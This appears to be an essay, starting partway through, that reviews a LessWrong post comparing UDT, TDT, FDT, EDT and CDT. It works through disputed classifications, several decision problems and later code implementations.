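| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same calculation and neither has used her number yet, so they break the tie the same way, say in favour of the third row. Each copy then looks up her own number. Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and each gets $10. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this sort of multi-agent dilemma in their footnote on choosing policies. Dai thought that TDT might share UDT1's bug but didn't understand TDT well enough to be sure.

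A better rule for breaking ties may not be enough to fix UDT1. The discussion under *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a later LessWrong post, includes a version of the game in which both agents prefer one of the two winning combinations, so there is no tie. The post's author argues that UDT1 still fails in this version if the agent is taken to look for a proof that a given output leads to a given utility. The agent can't prove anything useful about its own output alone, because the payoff also depends on what an agent with a different observation does.

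Another variant known on LessWrong has no tie either, and is easier to calculate. Someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and lets her choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and give her nothing if the two choices differ. The best policy is to take $20 on both heads and tails, which is what a UDT1.1 agent does.

Suppose a UDT1 agent treats her counterpart's choice as independent of her own and assigns probability r to the counterpart taking $20. Taking $20 is worth $20r on average, and taking $10 is worth $10(1 − r). If r is below one third, she takes $10. Her counterpart reasons the same way, so they both take $10, and she has no reason to think she made a mistake.

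An FDT-action agent could be in the same position. Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation for the transparent boxes uses one variable for the agent's output on seeing a full box and another for her output on seeing an empty one. When she supposes that the first changes, she keeps her prior probability for the second. An agent who treated heads and tails this way would take the $10 whenever r was low enough.

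#### McAllister's objection

LessWrong user Tyrrell McAllister objected that UDT1 can already solve the number assignment problem, because Dai left the mathematical intuition subroutine unspecified. Suppose copy 1's subroutine predicts with certainty that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2's predicts with certainty that copy 1 will choose A. Then copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so both predictions are correct and each copy gets $10 without having to compare policies.

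Vladimir Nesov called this cheating. If you can choose the subroutine's beliefs to suit the problem, you can "prove" that a UDT1 agent makes the best choice in any situation, or the worst. A real subroutine would be a general algorithm, and its designer wouldn't know the right answer in advance.

McAllister responded by looking for conditions on the subroutine that don't mention the right answer. The subroutine should forecast with certainty what would follow from each output. Its forecast should be correct for the output the agent actually gives, and also for the case where someone changes one copy's output while leaving the other's alone. McAllister went through every possibility and found that only two sets of beliefs meet all three conditions. The agent wins with either set. In one, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, and in the other they do the opposite.

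This is a better argument, but it doesn't carry over to the $10 or $20 game. Suppose the agent is certain, on both heads and tails, that her counterpart will take $10. She takes $10 both times, as she expected. If someone changed one of her choices to $20, the choices would no longer match and she would get nothing, which is also what she expected. These beliefs meet all of McAllister's conditions, but she still gets half of what she could have had. The conditions ensure that neither copy could do better by changing her choice alone, but the copies might still do better by changing together. McAllister was not optimistic that the conditions would be enough in other games.

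Dai doubted that McAllister had fully answered Nesov, but he didn't take a side in the dispute. He asked whether the approach could handle games between agents with different preferences, "which is ultimately what we're after", and suggested that the discussion might be moot if it couldn't. In his example, two players get nothing unless they choose different options, in which case one gets 5 and the other 4, depending on who chose which.

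riceissa's entry for this pair is therefore a little too definite. It has both UDT1 copies choosing A, but what they choose depends on a subroutine that nobody has specified. The author of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* reaches much the same view in the comments: the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 is sharp if the agents work by proof, and may blur if they rely on mathematical intuition. What the problem does establish is that a UDT1 agent can fail to coordinate with her own copy, while a UDT1.1 agent facing the same game will always succeed.

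## Which classifications are disputed, and how has the post been used?

Most of the disagreement concerns the last column of riceissa's table, where seven of the nine theories are listed as "logical". Abram Demski, commenting on the post, agreed that people talk about causal, evidential and logical theories, but called these "clusters rather than fully formalized options". For example, causal counterfactuals have several formal versions, though people on LessWrong nearly always mean Pearl's. "Logical" is the loosest cluster, because there is no accepted account of logical counterfactuals.

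Demski would rather split the column in two. One would show whether the agent supposes something about her physical act or about the output of her algorithm. The other would show whether she conditions on it, as an EDT agent does, or intervenes on it, as a CDT agent does.

| What she supposes | She conditions on it | She intervenes on it |
|---|---|---|
| Her act | EDT | CDT |
| Her algorithm's output | Dai's UDT | TDT, and FDT as the paper formulates it |

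riceissa's "logical" covers the whole bottom row.

### Conditioning or intervening

In Dai's UDT, the agent treats a statement about her source code's output like any other piece of news. In the FDT paper, she applies Pearl's "do" operator to the output instead. If V is the utility of the outcome and E is its expected value, she picks the action a that maximises one of these:

- Conditioning: E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)
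- Intervening: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The first version comes from a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares allow for "an evidential version of FDT". They don't use it because nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work with false logical sentences.

Soares has said that this disagreement is one reason the paper doesn't use the name UDT or cite Dai much. In an email that Rob Bensinger posted to LessWrong, Soares wrote that Dai doesn't endorse the paper's focus on causal graphs. As far as Soares remembered, this was also a reason Dai declined to co-author it. Soares had tried to keep the formalism general enough to include Dai's approach, but admitted that the paper's emphasis was elsewhere.

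Dai replied with three reasons for preferring to condition. First, conditioning seems simpler and more elegant. Second, Dai knew of no compelling argument for the causal-graph approach. Evidential UDT has unresolved problems, and Dai is happy for people to look into causal-style FDT as an alternative, but isn't convinced that it will provide the solutions. Third, UDT started out as evidential conditioning, and readers would have wondered what had changed Dai's mind if Dai had switched. These reasons don't show that intervening gives a wrong answer in any case.

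riceissa knew of no problem on which UDT1 and FDT-action give different answers. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* (2022) offers one. It starts from a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce FDT, in which an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
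| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Both twins know that they reason in the same way. A CDT agent defects because she gets $1,000 more whatever her twin does. EDT and FDT agents each cooperate for the same reasons that they take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The 2022 post makes the twins more realistic. Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and two agents will probably do so in slightly different ways, so their choices are outputs of different algorithms. If an agent intervenes on her own output, the other agent's output doesn't change, so she again gets $1,000 more by defecting. If she conditions on her output instead, she still learns something about the other's choice, because both agents are approximating the same ideal. With these payoffs, she cooperates if she thinks the other agent is more than 50.05% likely to match her choice, whether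 she cooperates or defects, which is the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem.

Conditioning and intervening can therefore give different answers, so by riceissa's own test Dai's UDT1 and the paper's FDT-action are different theories. But the example is less decisive than it looks, because an agent who intervenes may think there is some chance that both agents are running exactly the same algorithm. If they are, cooperating gains her $999,000, and if they aren't, it costs her $1,000, so she should cooperate if she puts the chance above one in a thousand. The post's author considers this reply and thinks the chance would be too small, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory, but whether it is too small depends on the payoffs.

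Conditioning and intervening also lead to different choices in Troll Bridge, a logical version of the smoking lesion problem. Most people who discuss Troll Bridge think the agent who conditions chooses wrongly.

### Is FDT closer to UDT or to TDT?

Demski has given another account of FDT's origin, warning that it was all third-hand. In this account, FDT began as an umbrella term for the kind of theory MIRI favoured, including both UDT and TDT. But the paper described FDT in TDT's style, with diagrams that look like causal models and an intervention on the algorithm's output. That description was too far from Dai's idea of UDT to include it, and FDT ended up as mostly a vaguer restatement of TDT.

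If Demski is right, riceissa should have grouped FDT-action with TDT instead of UDT1. The formulas only partly support this. FDT and TDT agents intervene on the same kind of variable, but only the TDT agent updates, and updating is what changes the answer on the post's standard problems. This makes riceissa's grouping the better guide to what an FDT agent will do, though Demski's better describes how it decides.

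Bensinger remembers the purpose of the name "FDT" differently. Bensinger's *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) is a transcript of a chat between people from MIRI, LessWrong and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In it, Bensinger says that FDT was supposed to cover updateless theories in which the agent identifies with her algorithm, whether she conditions or intervenes, and so not TDT. Bensinger thinks the paper didn't make clear that FDT allowed for conditioning. Bensinger's MIRI colleague Demski disagrees about what the name covers, saying in the same chat that FDT "may or may not be updateless" and that the updating kind is basically TDT.

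riceissa had read that UDT makes assumptions that FDT doesn't, but couldn't work out what they were and guessed that they had to do with viewing the world as a program. In the chat, Bensinger said he had heard someone describe UDT as "FDT + a theory of anthropics", anthropics being the study of how to reason about which observer you are. The extra claim, which you can reject and still accept FDT, is that only decisions matter and that it makes no sense to ask what you should expect to experience.

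The line between causal and logical theories is also unclear. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and published his comments as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that many causal decision theorists already value an act by what would happen if the agent chose it. Yudkowsky and Soares often write as though FDT does the same and they disagree with these theorists only about what would happen. In that case, FDT would be a special case of CDT.

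Schwarz finds that this reading fails for blackmail. An FDT agent refuses to pay a blackmailer because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Her case for refusing includes scenarios where nobody blackmails her and she has nothing to refuse, so she can't just be supposing that she performs the act. This is a good reason to keep acts and outputs in separate rows, as Demski does.

### Garrabrant's eight theories

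During the 2021 chat, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI added updating to Demski's two distinctions and described the result as a 2×2×2 cube. Filling it in with the theories above gives:

| What the agent takes herself to be | Updates? | Conditions | Intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical object | yes | EDT | CDT |
| A physical object | no | Updateless EDT | Updateless CDT |
| An algorithm | yes | Evidential TDT | TDT |
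| An algorithm | no | Dai's UDT | FDT, as in the paper |

Garrabrant thinks the FDT paper is really about the first column, and that most decision theorists haven't considered the idea that "I am an algorithm". The choice between conditioning and intervening is more controversial, even among people who accept that idea. Garrabrant partly believes that an ideal reasoner would be an updateless algorithm that conditions, but also that pretending to be an ideal reasoner can be catastrophic.

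The cube leaves out riceissa's distinction between actions and policies, and Demski wanted to restore it. Someone might get Newcomb's problem right because she understands that all her copies will choose as she does, yet still be confused when the boxes are transparent. In that version, the predictor responds to what she would do if she saw a full box, which is a fact about her policy. Demski suggested three options instead of two, which makes twelve theories: the agent controls one instance of herself, the actions of all her instances, or her policy.

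Demski also thinks TDT already included the idea that you control your policy, whereas riceissa classifies TDT as selecting actions. When Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked for a case that separates evaluating policies from being updateless, Demski gave counterfactual mugging. An agent who compares whole policies could still refuse to pay, because she has already ruled out heads. riceissa was therefore right to give the two properties separate columns, whatever the correct entry for TDT is.

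The cube also makes it easier to see what riceissa's pairs test. CDT and TDT differ only in what the agent takes herself to be, so Newcomb's problem isolates that difference. EDT and the paper's FDT differ in all three ways, so you can't tell from a disagreement between them alone which difference caused it.

### Do the theories face the same problem?

A LessWrong post from September 2022 uses the cube to argue that you can't directly compare FDT with CDT or EDT. Its author reasons that a decision problem includes an agent, so if one theory counts a physical body as the agent and another counts an algorithm, they address different problems, and saying that one outperforms the other means little.

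In the twin prisoner's dilemma, FDT cooperates and CDT defects only because they differ on whether the twin counts as you for the purposes of the decision. Updating can't explain the difference, since there is nothing to observe. The author compares the disagreement to one between two utilitarians who agree about ethics but disagree about which beings are conscious.

To show what goes wrong, the author invents "genetic decision theory", in which you are your genes. Identical twins who follow it count as the same agent, so they cooperate and end up with more money than CDT agents, but nobody would take this as evidence that you are your genes.

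One commenter replied that genetic decision theory does badly in other cases. If your identical twin follows a different decision theory, you cooperate and your twin defects. The theory implies that identical twins always choose alike, but anyone who grew up with a twin can observe that they sometimes choose differently. The same commenter thought CDT makes the opposite mistake in Newcomb's problem, because it rules out the possibility that the predictor contains a copy of the agent.

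The author agreed that the genetic view is bad, but said this was the point, since you should reject it for being inaccurate, regardless of winnings. A CDT agent could accept that the predictor contains a copy of her and still not care, because she can't causally affect it.

Another commenter suggested testing all the theories in a simulated world full of predictors and stranded hitchhikers to see which does best. The result would depend on how often each problem came up. FDT agents would do well in a world full of counterfactual muggings but badly in one full of Schwarz's Procreation problem. In that problem, an agent knows that having a child would make her miserable, but believes her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, she probably wouldn't exist, so FDT recommends having one.

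This objection is a bigger problem for the FDT paper than for riceissa's comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT is better because its agents get more utility. riceissa only needs the theories to give different answers to the same story, and they do, even if they differ on who is in it. The objection also doesn't affect the comparisons of TDT, UDT and FDT with one another, which were riceissa's main interest, because all three take the agent to be an algorithm.

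The argument continued in 2026. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) argues that LessWrong and academic philosophy have long disagreed because they are answering different questions. It quotes Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the academics' lack of interest to a "semantic disagreement" about what decision theory is for. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), published the same month, still found it "pretty unclear" what metaphysics makes sense for logical counterfactuals.

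### The EDT and UDT2 rows

riceissa calls the EDT in the table "naive" and admits to not understanding the more sophisticated versions. The difference matters in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. A lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them lung cancer. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time, and smoking itself is harmless.

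CDT and FDT agents smoke because their choice does not affect whether they have the lesion. A naive EDT agent treats smoking as evidence that she has it. The lesion raises her risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, so she does not smoke if smoking would raise her probability of having the lesion by even 0.11 percentage points. That increase would cost her about $1,078 in expectation, more than the $1,000 she gets from smoking.

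More sophisticated EDT agents can use the "tickle defence". The agent can already feel the urge to smoke, and once she has taken that into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she smokes. The September 2022 post similarly argues that if an EDT agent thinks of herself as an algorithm and smokes because she is following her decision theory, the statistics about ordinary smokers no longer apply to her.

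This affects riceissa's table of disagreements. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the tickle defence can also produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. That version would agree with CDT on the only problem riceissa uses to distinguish EDT from CDT. Distinguishing them would then require another problem, and Garrabrant suggests XOR blackmail, a puzzle about an extortion letter.

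Demski thinks an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem will learn to take one box if the predictor knows her choice better than she does. Otherwise she will come to see that her choice gives her no extra evidence about the prediction, and she will take both. On some contentious assumptions, a CDT agent who learns about causes by experiment would do the same, because no experiment could show her that her choice doesn't cause the prediction. riceissa's entry is correct for the standard formulas, but it may not hold for agents who have to learn how their world works.

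The UDT2 row has much less support. riceissa relied on a comment by Dai and a post by Vladimir Slepnev, assumed that UDT2 was still updateless and still used logical counterfactuals, and gave readers some search terms. UDT2 doesn't appear in the table of disagreements, so riceissa never tested whether it gives a different answer on any problem. In the 2021 chat, Demski said it doesn't make sense for an agent to evaluate different algorithms, since it can change its policy but not its whole algorithm. Demski wasn't talking about UDT2, but anyone who wants to defend "algorithm" as a third kind of option would need to answer this objection.

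### Dimensions missing from the table

Demski broadly agreed with riceissa's guess that reflective consistency should emerge from the rest of the theory. Demski wrote that if it were a setting, everyone would just set it to "yes". CDT shows why it can't be a setting, since according to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent who could rewrite herself would stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for any Newcomb-like problem already under way.

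Demski also pointed out that you can write the same problem as a game, a causal graph, a program or a logical theory. riceissa mentions graphs only as something FDT uses and UDT doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares play down the importance of graphs, explaining in a footnote that their arguments rely only on which variables are independent of each other.

The 2026 post on the "entangled dimensions" of decision theory also covers how the agent scores a gamble once she knows the probabilities, which riceissa and Garrabrant both leave out. All the formulas in riceissa's post use expected utility, but some philosophers and economists defend other rules, including ones that give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

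In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, a cost of $100 on tails and a prize of $Z on heads, an updateless agent who maximises expected money pays if Z is more than 100. A risk-averse updateless agent might instead square the probability of getting the better outcome, so that a half counts as a quarter. Paying is then worth −100 + ¼ × (Z + 100), and she pays only if Z is more than 300. With a prize of $250, the first agent would pay and the second would refuse, although their rows in riceissa's table are identical.

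Even so, this rule wouldn't change any of riceissa's answers for the updateless theories in counterfactual mugging or Newcomb's problem. The usual $10,000 prize in counterfactual mugging is far above both thresholds, and an FDT agent who squares probabilities in Newcomb's problem values one-boxing at $980,100 and two-boxing at $1,100. The new dimension matters more for someone building a general theory than for someone trying to tell UDT from FDT. It also isn't independent of the other dimensions, since an agent who uses one of these rules and updates as she goes can reverse her own plans.

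### Later use

According to its LessWrong page, eight posts link to the comparison. They include a review of AI alignment work from 2018 and 2019, the two posts from September 2022, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* from November 2023. The September 2022 post on comparability seems to cite it for the "fairly minor" differences between FDT and UDT. Such a link shows that people found the post useful, but not that they checked it. The other 2022 post tests the comparison more, by giving an example where the differences may not be minor.

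The post has also been of some use to programmers. More than six years after it appeared, Alex Flint commented with a Python implementation of CDT, EDT and "something I'm generically calling 'FDT'". The core of all three took about 45 lines. Flint guessed that this FDT was some particular variant and asked how to add UDT1 or UDT1.1.

The code did not yet represent observations, so it could not be used to model Parfit's hitchhiker or XOR blackmail. It also could not be used to distinguish TDT from FDT-action, according to riceissa's classification. Gurkenglas added diagrams a few days later, and then a table of possible worlds with their probabilities and utilities, which Flint had requested for debugging. Neither addition dealt with observations. Flint planned to write a full post after implementing more theories and problems.

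*Implementing Decision Theory*, a separate project, describes a format for writing decision problems, Python code for CDT, EDT and UDT, and a simulator that logs each theory's calculations. The format can express Parfit's hitchhiker, counterfactual mugging and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, so a programmer could check several of riceissa's answers by running those problems in the simulator.
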